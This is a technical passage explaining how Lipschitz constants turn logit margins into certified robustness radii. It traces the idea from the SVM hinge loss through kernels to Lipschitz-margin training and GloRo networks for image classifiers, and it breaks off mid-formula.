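# Large-margin training for Lipschitz classifiers: from the SVM hinge loss to a guaranteed distance in input space

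## How do a score gap and a Lipschitz constant guarantee a distance?

Large-margin training for Lipschitz classifiers trains a classifier, usually a neural network, so that its predictions come with a guaranteed distance. Changing an input by less than this distance cannot change the prediction. The method combines two older ideas. A Lipschitz classifier's scores cannot change faster than a known rate as the input changes. A large-margin classifier keeps its training examples well away from its decision boundary, where the predicted label switches. Most of the research is on images, where an input is a list of pixel values and the distance between two images is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared differences between their pixels.

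Interest in such guarantees grew out of adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice but still change a network's output. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues trace the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues evaded support vector machines and neural networks with deliberately altered inputs, and Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise of the same size rarely has this effect, because it almost never points in the worst direction, which an attacker searches for.

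Many defences make attacks harder without ruling them out. The standard one is adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, but researchers can measure its success only against the attacks they know. Other methods give guarantees but require heavy computation. Exact verification of a network with the common ReLU activation (which replaces negative values by zero) is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large networks. Randomized smoothing classifies an input by a vote over noisy copies of it. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and a single image can need around 100,000 copies, according to Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. With a known Lipschitz constant, running the network once is enough for a deterministic guarantee.

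### Two kinds of margin

For each class a network computes a logit, a raw score before any conversion to probabilities, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. Write f(x) for the vector of logits at input x and y for the true class. The logit margin is

M(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x),

the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The input-space margin is something else: the distance from x to the nearest point that gets another label.

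A large logit margin does not by itself guarantee a large margin in input space. Multiplying the weights and biases of a network's last layer by 100 turns a logit margin of 2 into 200 but leaves every decision boundary where it was. Two networks can also have the same logit margin at an image while the logits of one change gently around it and those of the other change steeply. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) warns that maximizing the logit margin during training does not necessarily increase the margin in input space. Converting a logit margin into a guaranteed distance also requires a bound on how steeply the logits can change.

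### The certificate

The Lipschitz constant supplies that bound. A function f has Lipschitz constant K, in the Euclidean norm ‖·‖, if K is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

K is the largest change in output per unit change in input, anywhere in the input space. Its exact value is hard to compute for a deep network, but any proven upper bound is enough to guarantee a distance, so K will also refer to such a bound.

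Take the binary case first. The classifier has a single score f(x) and predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Let x′ be any point where the score is zero or has the opposite sign. Then

|f(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖,
and so ‖x − x′‖ ≥ |f(x)|/K.

Any point that the classifier labels differently from x is at least |f(x)|/K away from x. This distance is the certified radius, and the argument that yields it is the certificate. The normalised score g(x) = f(x)/K is in units of input distance, and its absolute value is the certified radius.

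The certified radius is a lower bound on the input-space margin. The two are equal only if the score falls at rate K along the entire shortest path to the boundary. If a score has slope 1 between the input and the boundary but slope 10 in some distant region, K is 10 and the certified radius is a tenth of the true distance.

With several classes an extra factor appears, the square root of two. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that a perturbation smaller than M(x)/(√2·K) cannot change a correct prediction. A shorter derivation, close to the one that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) give in their survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, shows where the factor comes from. Pick a rival class j. The gap f_y − f_j is the inner product of the logit vector with a vector that has +1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. That vector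 has length √(1² + 1²) = √2. If a perturbation δ moves the input, the logit vector moves by at most K‖δ‖, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the gap changes by at most √2·K·‖δ‖. Every gap starts at M(x) or more, so every gap stays positive as long as

‖δ‖ < M(x)/(√2·K).

In the worst case, the true class's logit falls by K‖δ‖/√2 and the rival's rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by √2K‖δ‖.

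The factor of √2 is necessary, as an example with two logits shows. Let t be one coordinate of the input and let the logits be t/√2 and −t/√2. This function has K = 1 and, for positive t, a logit margin of √2·t, and its boundary lies at distance t, which is exactly M/√2. The factor disappears only if K bounds the difference of the two logits directly, as in the binary case. The two-logit example in Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, has no √2, which is correct in the Euclidean norm only if K is defined that way. The factor also depends on how distance is measured. Zhang and colleagues give a general form in which the √2 becomes 2 when the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any single pixel value.

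If the logit margin is 2.0, a network with Lipschitz constant K = 1 has a certified radius of 2.0/1.414 = 1.41, and a network with K = 10 has a radius of 0.141. Doubling all the logits of the second network raises its margin to 4.0 and its K to 20, so the radius is still 0.141.

Brau and colleagues show the same effect in trained networks. They plotted the logit margin of two networks around one image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. One was a ResNet-56, a conventional deep network with no control over K. The other was a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most one whatever its weights. The ResNet had a logit margin of 10.2 at the image, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula above corresponds to a logit margin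 of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin was therefore about thirty times larger, yet its label changed within less than a third of the distance. The difference in distance may be even larger, because 0.24 is only a lower bound on how far the 1-Lipschitz network's label stays the same. This is only one image, though, so it is little evidence of how large the difference usually is.

### A separate constant for each pair of classes

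The bound √2·K is the same for every pair of classes, and bounding each gap separately is tighter. If K_yj is a Lipschitz constant for the difference f_y − f_j, the certified radius is the smallest value of (f_y(x) − f_j(x))/K_yj over all rival classes j. By the argument above, the true constant of a difference is at most √2 times the true K, so exact pairwise constants cannot give a smaller radius than √2·K does, and they often give a larger one.

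The pairwise constant K_yj can certify a larger radius because changes shared by the two logits cancel. Tsuzuku and colleagues compute it as the Lipschitz bound of everything before the last layer, multiplied by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. Suppose the earlier layers have bound 1 and the two weight vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first feature raises both logits equally and cancels in the difference, which is (0, 2), with length 2. A logit margin of 2.0 therefore certifies a radius of 1.0. The bound for the whole logit vector is K = √18 = 4.24, so the general formula certifies only 0.33. Adding the separate bounds of the two logits certifies slightly less, 0.32, because it allows for the true class's logit falling and the rival's rising, both at their maximum rates. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021)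 starts from that sum and replaces it with the pairwise constant for this reason.

The class with the second-highest logit need not be the one that limits the radius. If a rival is 2 logits behind and its pairwise Lipschitz constant is 1, the decision boundary with that rival is at least 2 away. If another rival is 3 logits behind but its constant is 3, its boundary may be only 1 away.

### Where K comes from

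A feed-forward network applies its layers in sequence, so the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. If the first layer stretches distances by a factor of at most K₁ and the second by at most K₂, the two together stretch them by at most K₁·K₂.

For a linear layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the stretching factor is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W can lengthen any vector. (It is also the largest singular value of W.) A matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has spectral norm 3. Adding a constant bias changes nothing, since it shifts all outputs equally. A convolution, the usual layer in image networks, is a linear map too and has a spectral norm like any other. ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so it counts as 1. For a network with L linear layers this gives

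K ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_L‖.

Software usually computes each norm by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W, then by W's transpose, and rescales the result to length one. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the factor by which W stretches it approaches the spectral norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues run only one such step per training update, because the weights change little between updates. Once training ends, the norms are fixed, so K can be computed once and used for all future inputs.

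The product of the layer norms can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers with norm 1.1 give a bound of 6.7, and twenty with norm 2 give a bound above one million. The product can also be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. 1-Lipschitz networks are appealing because every layer has a norm of at most one, so the product cannot exceed one. Standard transformers, the networks behind language models, don't allow such a bound because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant, as Brau and colleagues explain.

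### Certified accuracy

Certified radii differ from input to input, so researchers summarize them with certified accuracy at radius ε, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. If a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 600 of those have a certified radius of at least ε, its ordinary accuracy is 80% and its certified accuracy at ε is 60%. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and safe at distance ε lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

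On colour images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual test radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424, where 255 is the highest pixel value in an ordinary 8-bit image. A radius of 36/255 allows only a small change, such as 36 brightness levels in one colour value of one pixel, or about 0.65 of a level in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The 1-Lipschitz network in the comparison with the ResNet-56 would pass at the first radius for that image and fail at the second. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, Leino and colleagues test at a much larger radius of 1.58.

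The certificate guarantees that the prediction will not change within the radius, but the prediction may be wrong. The true label is unknown when a network is in use, so the radius is computed from the gap between the two largest logits. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog with a wide gap, the certificate guarantees that it will also classify every nearby image as a dog. Test sets do have labels, so a mistake can be given a radius of zero. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, where the radius is zero whenever the logit margin is negative.

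### Cross-entropy and the logistic function

Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly and that the training procedure reduces step by step. The standard loss for classification is cross-entropy. In the binary case it starts from the logistic function

h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0 and flattens out towards 0 and 1 on either side. With labels y = −1 and y = +1, the probability that the network gives to the correct label is h(y·f(x)), and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

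−log h(y·f(x)) = log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))).

The logistic loss is about 0.69 at a score of zero. It is roughly the size of the score for a confident mistake, and close to zero but always positive for a confident correct answer. With more than two classes, softmax replaces the logistic function. It gives class j the probability e^(f_j) divided by the sum of e^(f_k) over all classes k, and the loss is again the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For two classes, softmax reduces to the logistic function of the difference between the logits.

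Multiplying the logistic function's argument by a larger factor s, the inverse temperature, makes the function steeper. Losch and colleagues point out that common practice keeps the function's width fixed, in effect setting s = 1, whatever the scale of the network's outputs.

Cross-entropy does not take the Lipschitz constant K into account. In a two-class problem, a logit margin of 2.0 gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.127 whether K is 1 and the certified radius is 1.41, or K is 10 and the radius is 0.141. Doubling the logits lowers the loss to 0.018 but leaves the radius unchanged, because it also doubles K. Training on cross-entropy alone can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the network steeper. A loss meant to increase the radius has to account for K or be used with a network whose K is fixed.

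## How does a support vector machine turn a hinge loss into a distance?

The support vector machine (SVM) fixes the scale on which it measures the score and then penalizes steepness, so its training does take K into account. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, gave it the form that most later work builds on. They wanted a wide margin to help the classifier label new data correctly, not to protect it against an attacker. Unlike a deep network, a linear SVM has a Lipschitz constant that is easy to compute exactly and a certified radius that equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

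### Score and distance in a linear classifier

A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, w·x is its inner product with the input and b is a constant. For any two inputs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| = |w·(x − x′)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖x − x′‖,

with equality when x − x′ points along w. The Lipschitz constant is therefore K = ‖w‖. The slope is also the same everywhere, so the certified radius |f(x)|/‖w‖ is the exact distance to the boundary, and an output margin of 1 is an input distance of 1/‖w‖.

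For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (0.6, 0.2), the score is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The norm of w is 5, so the distance from x to the boundary is 2.6/5 = 0.52. The nearest boundary point is (0.288, −0.216), where the score is 0.864 − 0.864 = 0. Doubling w to (6, 8) doubles the score to 5.2 and the norm to 10, so the distance is still 0.52.

Because of this freedom of scale, an SVM has to fix either the output margin or the norm. If training simply minimized ‖w‖, it would end at w = 0. One solution is to set ‖w‖ = 1 and maximize the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training samples, with labels y = ±1 as before. Cortes and Vapnik take the other route. They require

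y·f(x) ≥ 1 for every training sample

and look for the shortest w that satisfies this. On data that a hyperplane can separate, both routes lead to the same boundary. The empty band between the two classes is 2/‖w‖ wide, 1/‖w‖ on each side, so the shortest w gives the widest band. The samples that lie exactly on the edge of the band, where y·f(x) = 1, are the support vectors, and they alone determine w.

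### Slack and the hinge

Real data often cannot meet the requirement, because the classes overlap or someone has mislabelled a sample. Cortes and Vapnik therefore give each sample i a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, which relaxes its requirement to y·f(x) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, and they charge for the slack. In the version now in general use, training minimizes

½‖w‖² + C · (ξ₁ + … + ξ_m)

over m samples, where the constant C sets the price of slack. (In their main text and experiments they square the sum of the slacks; the plain sum is in their appendix.) They would have preferred to charge for the number of violations, but finding the hyperplane with the fewest training errors is NP-complete, whereas the sum of slacks leads to a convex problem that standard software can solve.

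No sample will use more slack than it needs, so at the optimum ξ is equal to

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

This is the hinge loss. It is zero once the output margin reaches 1, and below that it rises in a straight line. A slack between 0 and 1 belongs to a sample that is on the correct side of the boundary but inside the band, and a slack above 1 to a sample on the wrong side. With the normalised score g = f/‖w‖, the hinge becomes

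‖w‖ · max(0, 1/‖w‖ − y·g(x)),

which is the shortfall in input distance multiplied by the Lipschitz constant. The demanded distance is 1/‖w‖.

Four points on a line show how C affects this distance. Let the points 0.5 and 2 have label +1, and −0.5 and −2 have label −1. By symmetry b = 0, so f(x) = w·x. If C is 2 or more, the solution is w = 2, so the required distance is 0.5, and every point meets it. If C = 1, the solution is w = 1 and the required distance is 1. The two inner points are only 0.5 from the boundary, so each has a slack of 0.5. The smaller penalty on slack has widened the band, and these two points now lie inside it. A user who wants a particular distance can only adjust C and check the resulting 1/‖w‖.

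### The hinge under the worst perturbation

A target distance ε can enter the loss directly. Suppose an attacker may move each sample by a perturbation δ of length at most ε, and training should minimize the hinge at the moved point. The score changes by w·δ, so

y·f(x + δ) = y·f(x) + y·w·δ ≥ y·f(x) − ε‖w‖.

The attacker reaches this lower limit by moving the sample a distance ε straight towards the boundary, or further away from it if the sample is already on the wrong side. The hinge never falls as y·f decreases, so its largest value over all allowed perturbations is

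max(0, 1 + ε‖w‖ − y·f(x)).

The attack raises the offset from 1 to 1 + ε‖w‖. This formula is exact for a linear classifier, so training on it is the same as training against a perfect attacker, without having to search for perturbations.

The sample above has score 2.6 and label +1, so its ordinary hinge is zero. With ε = 0.4, its worst-case hinge is 1 + 0.4·5 − 2.6 = 0.4. The attacker would move the sample to (0.36, −0.12), where the score is 0.6 and the ordinary hinge is 0.4. The worst-case hinge is zero only when the sample is at least ε + 1/‖w‖ = 0.6 from the boundary, and this sample is only 0.52 away.

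The 1 in the offset is still necessary. Without it, setting w and b to zero would bring every sample's loss to zero.

If f is not linear but has Lipschitz constant K, the same steps give max(0, 1 + εK − y·f(x)) as an upper bound on the worst-case hinge loss. The bound is loose wherever the score changes at a rate below K near the sample. Losch and colleagues say the SVM's loss can be extended to neural networks by multiplying the offset by K or by penalizing K.

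### One perturbation budget for the whole training set

The ordinary SVM has no ε‖w‖ inside its hinge, but its norm penalty also corresponds to an attack. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, consider an attacker who has one budget c for all m training samples together, so that ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δ_m‖ ≤ c. They prove that the largest total hinge loss such an attacker can cause is

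c‖w‖ + the sum of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) over the unperturbed samples.

The proof first shows that moving one sample by a distance a raises its hinge loss by at most a‖w‖, so the whole budget c can add at most c‖w‖. It then shows that the attacker can reach this maximum if no hyperplane separates the data. The attacker needs a sample already on the sloped part of the hinge, and every choice of w and b leaves at least one, so the attacker can use the whole budget on it.

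The equality depends on that condition, because the formula can overstate the damage when the data are separable. For example, suppose the data are two points, +1 and −1, labelled by their signs, and the attack budget is 0.5. The classifier f(x) = 2x has zero hinge loss even after the attack, because a point moved from 1 to 0.5 still has a score of 1. But the formula gives this classifier a loss of 0.5·2 = 1, and gives f(x) = x a lower loss.

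The penalty is ‖w‖ rather than the standard SVM's ½‖w‖², but Xu and colleagues note that the two problems are equivalent once the trade-off constant is adjusted. The choice of norm depends on how perturbations are measured. If their size is measured by Euclidean length, the penalty is the Euclidean norm of w. If it is measured by the largest change to any one coordinate, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

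Previous robust classifiers had mostly added protection to an SVM that already had a norm penalty, as *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) observes. Xu and colleagues derive the penalty itself from the attack. Their attack differs from the one behind the worst-case hinge, and a small example shows how much this matters. Let ‖w‖ = 5, and let three samples have the values of y·f(x) in the first column.

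| y·f(x) | Ordinary hinge | Each sample moves by up to 0.4 | All samples share a budget of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total | 1.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |

With a shared budget, the attacker uses all of it on the sample that the classifier already gets wrong. The second sample adds nothing to the loss, even though it is only 0.24 from the boundary. If each sample has its own budget, the second sample adds 1.8. The norm penalty penalizes a large w equally wherever the samples lie, while the offset inside the hinge does so only through samples that are too close to the boundary.

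Xu and colleagues regard separate allowances as overly conservative, because they let all m samples move in their worst directions at once, for a total perturbation of up to mc. That objection is fair if the perturbations are measurement noise, but an attacker at test time can perturb every input by the full amount. The offset therefore belongs inside the hinge when the goal is a guaranteed distance at each input.

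The same paper uses robustness to explain why SVMs generalize. The idea is to treat the test set as a perturbed copy of the training set. Pair each test sample with a training sample that has the same label and lies within distance c. The error rate on test data is then at most

γ + c‖w‖ + the average hinge loss on the training data,

where γ is the share of test samples without a partner. Xu and colleagues prove that γ goes to zero as the training set grows. Convergence can be extremely slow, though. Their proof divides the input space into cubes of side c/√n, where n is the number of input dimensions, and the bound on γ becomes useful only when there are several times more samples than cubes. For images of 16 by 16 pixels with values from 0 to 1, even a generous c = 1 requires 16²⁵⁶ cubes, or more than 10³⁰⁸. The theorem therefore establishes what happens in the limit, but it cannot account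 for the accuracy of an SVM trained on a few thousand images.

### Kernels move the margin to another space

Many problems need a curved boundary. An SVM gets one by applying a fixed nonlinear feature map Φ to the input and separating the results with a hyperplane, so that f(x) = w·Φ(x) + b. The feature space can even have infinitely many dimensions, because the computation needs only inner products between mapped inputs. A kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′) gives these without computing Φ.

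Cortes and Vapnik tested polynomial kernels on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, with 7,300 images for training and 2,000 for testing. The linear SVM got 12.0% of the test images wrong. A polynomial of degree 2 reduced this to 4.7%, and one of degree 7, with a feature space of about 10¹⁶ dimensions, reduced it to 4.3%. To explain why so many dimensions did no harm, they cite a bound that does not include the number of dimensions. For separable data, it limits the expected test error to at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training samples.

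These error rates don't measure how far the images are from the boundary in pixel space. In a kernel SVM, the margin 1/‖w‖ is a distance in feature space, and converting it to a distance in input space requires the Lipschitz constant of the feature map Φ. If Φ stretches distances by at most a factor L, then f has Lipschitz constant at most L‖w‖, and an input x with score f(x) is at least |f(x)|/(L‖w‖) from the boundary.

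For the Gaussian kernel of width r, k(x, x′) = e^(−d²/(2r²)) with d = ‖x − x′‖, this factor is 1/r. Xu and colleagues give the general step, which is to expand the squared distance between two feature vectors into kernel values. Here it yields

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) = 2 − 2e^(−d²/(2r²)) ≤ d²/r²,

where the last step uses 1 − e^(−t) ≤ t. An output margin of 1 therefore guarantees an input distance of at least r/‖w‖. With r = 2, ‖w‖ = 5 and a score of 2.6, the distance in feature space is 0.52 and the guaranteed distance in input space is 1.04. A wider kernel does not automatically increase the guarantee, because training with a different r also produces a different ‖w‖. Conventions for the width vary as well. Cortes and Vapnik write the exponent as −d²/σ², and the factor is then √2/σ.

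The guarantee is now only a lower bound. The distance of 0.52 is exact in feature space, but the nearest point of the hyperplane usually corresponds to no input. For example, all feature vectors of a Gaussian kernel have length 1, while the nearest point of the hyperplane generally has a different length. The step from d to d/r also makes the bound slightly looser. In the example, using the exact exponential expression instead raises the guaranteed distance from 1.04 to 1.08.

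Some other kernels have no finite factor. The features of a polynomial kernel of degree 2 include squared coordinates, whose slope grows with the coordinate, so Φ has a Lipschitz constant only on a bounded region. That is enough for images, whose pixel values are bounded. As a warning, Xu and colleagues construct a worse case, the kernel that equals 1 when x = x′ and 0 otherwise. Any change to the input, however small, moves the feature vector by √2, so a margin in feature space guarantees no distance in input space. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training set perfectly, but it gives every other input the same label.

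Gaussian kernels can separate any set of distinct training points, so the shared-budget result's non-separability condition fails. The sum of c‖w‖ and the hinge losses is then only an upper bound on the total hinge loss that a perturbation in feature space can cause.

### From the norm to the Lipschitz constant

The argument that leads from a score to a distance uses nothing about w except that it bounds the slope. von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, therefore drop w and keep the bound. They want to classify objects for which a distance is easier to define than an inner product, such as text strings, which one can compare by the number of edits that turn one into the other. Their soft-margin classifier minimizes

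K + C · (ξ₁ + … + ξ_m), subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0,

where K is the Lipschitz constant of f and f may be any bounded Lipschitz function on the space. Every training point that needs no slack is at least 1/K from the boundary. They also show that 1/K is a margin in the SVM's sense. Any bounded metric space fits, with all its distances intact, into a larger vector space in which f becomes a linear function whose norm is K. If the inputs already have an inner product and f must be linear, the method chooses the same function as an SVM.

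Searching over all Lipschitz functions sounds impossible, but the problem reduces to a linear program. Its unknowns are the values aᵢ that f takes at the training points, the slacks, and K. For every pair of training points there is a constraint

aᵢ − aⱼ ≤ K · d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where d is the distance. Once the program has found the values, an explicit formula extends them to the rest of the space without increasing K. At a new point x, the values aᵢ + K·d(x, xᵢ) are upper limits on what f can be and the values aᵢ − K·d(x, xᵢ) are lower limits, and f(x) is the average of the smallest upper limit and the largest lower one. The number of constraints grows with the square of the number of samples, so 60,000 training images would need 3.6 billion of them.

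Without slack, the solution turns out to be a familiar method. The score has to rise from −1 to +1 between the two closest points of opposite classes. If D is the distance between them, K cannot be less than 2/D. The function

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative sample − distance to the nearest positive sample)/D

attains this value and meets every constraint. Its sign is the label of the nearest training sample, which makes the nearest-neighbour classifier a large-margin classifier.

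This equivalence is also a weakness, because a nearest-neighbour classifier reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. If a mislabelled sample lies 0.01 from a correctly labelled one with the opposite label, K is at least 200 and the required distance is at most 0.005 for the whole training set. With slack, the classifier does not have to fit such a sample, but von Luxburg and Bousquet warn that optimizing over all Lipschitz functions may still overfit, and they recommend a smaller set of functions.

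Their generalization bound makes the reason precise. For any set of functions chosen in advance, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of m training samples, every function in the set satisfies

expected loss ≤ average training loss + 2R + √(8·log(2/p)/m).

The loss here is a hinge capped at 1. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in the set can match random labels on m points. For the set of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most K, R is proportional to K, so a smaller K improves the bound. But on a cube with n ≥ 3 dimensions, R falls only as m^(−1/n), so halving it takes 2ⁿ times as many samples. That is 8 times as many in three dimensions and about 10⁷⁷ times as many for a 16-by-16 image.

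A smaller set of functions can avoid this. Von Luxburg and Bousquet analyse one example, which contains only weighted sums of distances to individual points, with a limit on the total absolute weight. That limit also bounds K, but R now falls as 1/√m in any number of dimensions, so quadrupling the number of samples halves it.

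## How is the hinge loss carried over to a neural network?

The classifier of von Luxburg and Bousquet already penalizes K instead of ‖w‖, but it needs a constraint for every pair of training samples. A neural network avoids these constraints because gradient descent can adjust its weights a few samples at a time. The bound K, the product of the layer norms, has a gradient with respect to these weights, so training can lower a loss that contains K by changing K as well as the scores. The remaining choice is where in the loss to put K.

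### Three places for the Lipschitz constant

Form A keeps the SVM's offset of 1 and adds a penalty on K with weight λ:

λK + the average of max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

Form B multiplies the offset by K, so that it always corresponds to the same input distance ε:

max(0, εK − y·f(x)).

Form C divides the score by K and compares the result with ε directly:

max(0, ε − y·f(x)/K) = max(0, ε − y·g(x)).

Form A demands a distance of 1/K, which nobody knows until training ends, just as in the SVM. With forms B and C, the user chooses ε in advance. Both are zero exactly when y·g(x) is at least ε, so they agree on which samples pass, but they differ in how much they charge for a failure. Since f = K·g,

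max(0, εK − y·f(x)) = K · max(0, ε − y·g(x)),

and form B is K times form C. In a 1-Lipschitz network, where K = 1, both reduce to max(0, ε − y·f(x)).

Because of the factor K, training can reduce form B just by shrinking the network's outputs. Dividing all the outputs by 10 also divides K by 10, which cuts every positive loss to a tenth without moving any boundary. In the limit, the network outputs zero everywhere, K is zero, and form B is zero for every sample, as it also is for a network that puts every sample at least ε from the boundary. Form C does not have this problem, because rescaling the network leaves g unchanged.

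The worst-case hinge from the linear case, max(0, 1 + εK − y·f(x)), removes the trivial solution through its constant 1, since the zero function now costs 1 per sample. A logistic loss does the same without an explicit constant. If log(1 + e^(εK − y·f(x))) replaces the hinge, the zero function costs log 2 = 0.69 per sample. Both losses depend on the excess distance y·g(x) − ε, which is positive for a sample that exceeds its target and negative for one that misses it:

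worst-case hinge = max(0, 1 − K·(y·g(x) − ε)),
logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−K·(y·g(x) − ε))).

A smaller K still lowers the loss of a sample that falls short of its target, but it raises the logistic loss of a sample that exceeds the target. K settles where these two effects balance.

The table follows one sample with a certified radius of 0.3 and a target of 0.5 while the whole network is rescaled.

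| K | y·f(x) | Form A, hinge only | Form B | Form C | Worst-case hinge | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.70 |

The hinge loss in form A falls as the network gets steeper, and only the penalty λK limits the steepness. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that this penalty would be useless without a fixed output margin, because rescaling the outputs could bring K down to any value.

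### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues built Lipschitz-margin training, a multiclass version of form B that uses a logistic loss. One training step works as follows.

1. The network computes the logits for a batch of images.
2. Power iteration updates the estimated norm of each linear layer, and the layer constants combine into K. Where the network sums the outputs of two branches, their constants add up.
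3. The procedure adds √2·ε·K to every logit except that of the true class. (Tsuzuku and colleagues write c for the target distance ε.)
4. Softmax and cross-entropy turn the altered logits into a loss.
5. Gradient descent updates the weights. Because K depends on the weights, an update can lower the loss by widening the logit margin or by reducing K.

After step 3, the true class still has the highest logit only if M(x) > √2·ε·K, which is the condition for a certified radius above ε. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(√2εK − M(x))). The additions are used only during training, and finding K adds about as much computation as one more image in the batch.

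The estimate of K includes batch normalization layers, which rescale each feature according to its spread in the training data. Earlier methods limited the norms of the weight matrices but ignored these layers, which could undo the limit by scaling the features back up.

Two adjustments make training more stable. The first is to start with a small target distance and raise it to its full value over the first five passes through the data. The second is to multiply the offset by the ratio M(x)/(√2·ε·K), clipped to between 0 and 1. For a misclassified image this factor is 0, which leaves ordinary cross-entropy. For a correctly classified image that misses the target, the scaled offset is M(x), which raises the highest rival score to equal the true class's score. The factor is treated as a constant when computing gradients, so gradient descent can still reduce the loss by lowering K.

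Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if the target is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function. Changing the input never changes its prediction, because it gives every image the same label. They describe their method as an interpolation between such a function and the accurate but steep network that ordinary training produces.

In the 2018 experiments by Tsuzuku and colleagues, a small network for MNIST had a median certified radius of 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training. DeepFool, an attack that searches for short perturbations, changed the ordinary network's predictions at a median distance of 0.97, which is less than the median radius guaranteed for the new network. Much of the gain came from a tighter bound. K was about 40 times the steepest slope the researchers could find in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the steepest they could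 find after Lipschitz-margin training.

On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, they trained a 16-layer residual network with a target of 0.01.

| Training method | Accuracy | Under attack, length 0.2 | Under attack, length 0.5 | Under attack, length 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Penalty on the layer norms | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
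| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Penalizing the layer norms resembles form A, but it did almost nothing here. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the difference to their loss also enlarging the logit margin and taking batch normalization into account. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the offset. The guarantees were far weaker than the attack results. The median certified radius was 0.029, about a fifth of the smallest radius now in common use for colour images. A target of 0.1 and some changes to the layers raised the median above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

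### GloRo: a class for inputs without a certificate

Leino and colleagues add a class instead of changing the existing logits. Their GloRo Nets (short for globally robust) have one more logit than there are classes. If j is the class with the highest ordinary logit, the extra logit is

f_⊥(x) = max_{i≠j} (f_i(x) + ε·K_ij),

where K_ij is the pairwise constant for classes i and j, and ⊥ means "cannot certify". Within a distance of ε, rival i can gain at most ε·K_ij on the predicted class. The extra logit is therefore the level that class j must exceed to be safe from every rival.

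The logit of class j exceeds that of ⊥ exactly when f_j(x) − f_i(x) > ε·K_ij for every other class i, which is the condition for a certified radius above ε. If ⊥ has the highest logit, the input is not certified at distance ε. The extended network classifies an image correctly exactly when the original network both classifies it correctly and certifies it, so its ordinary accuracy equals the original network's certified accuracy.

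This makes training simple. A label is a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class, and the training procedure appends another 0 for ⊥. No image has ⊥ as its correct answer. Cross-entropy on all the logits then penalizes wrong predictions and missing certificates alike. In a two-class problem, the loss for a correctly classified image is

log(1 + e^(−M(x)) + e^(εK − M(x))),

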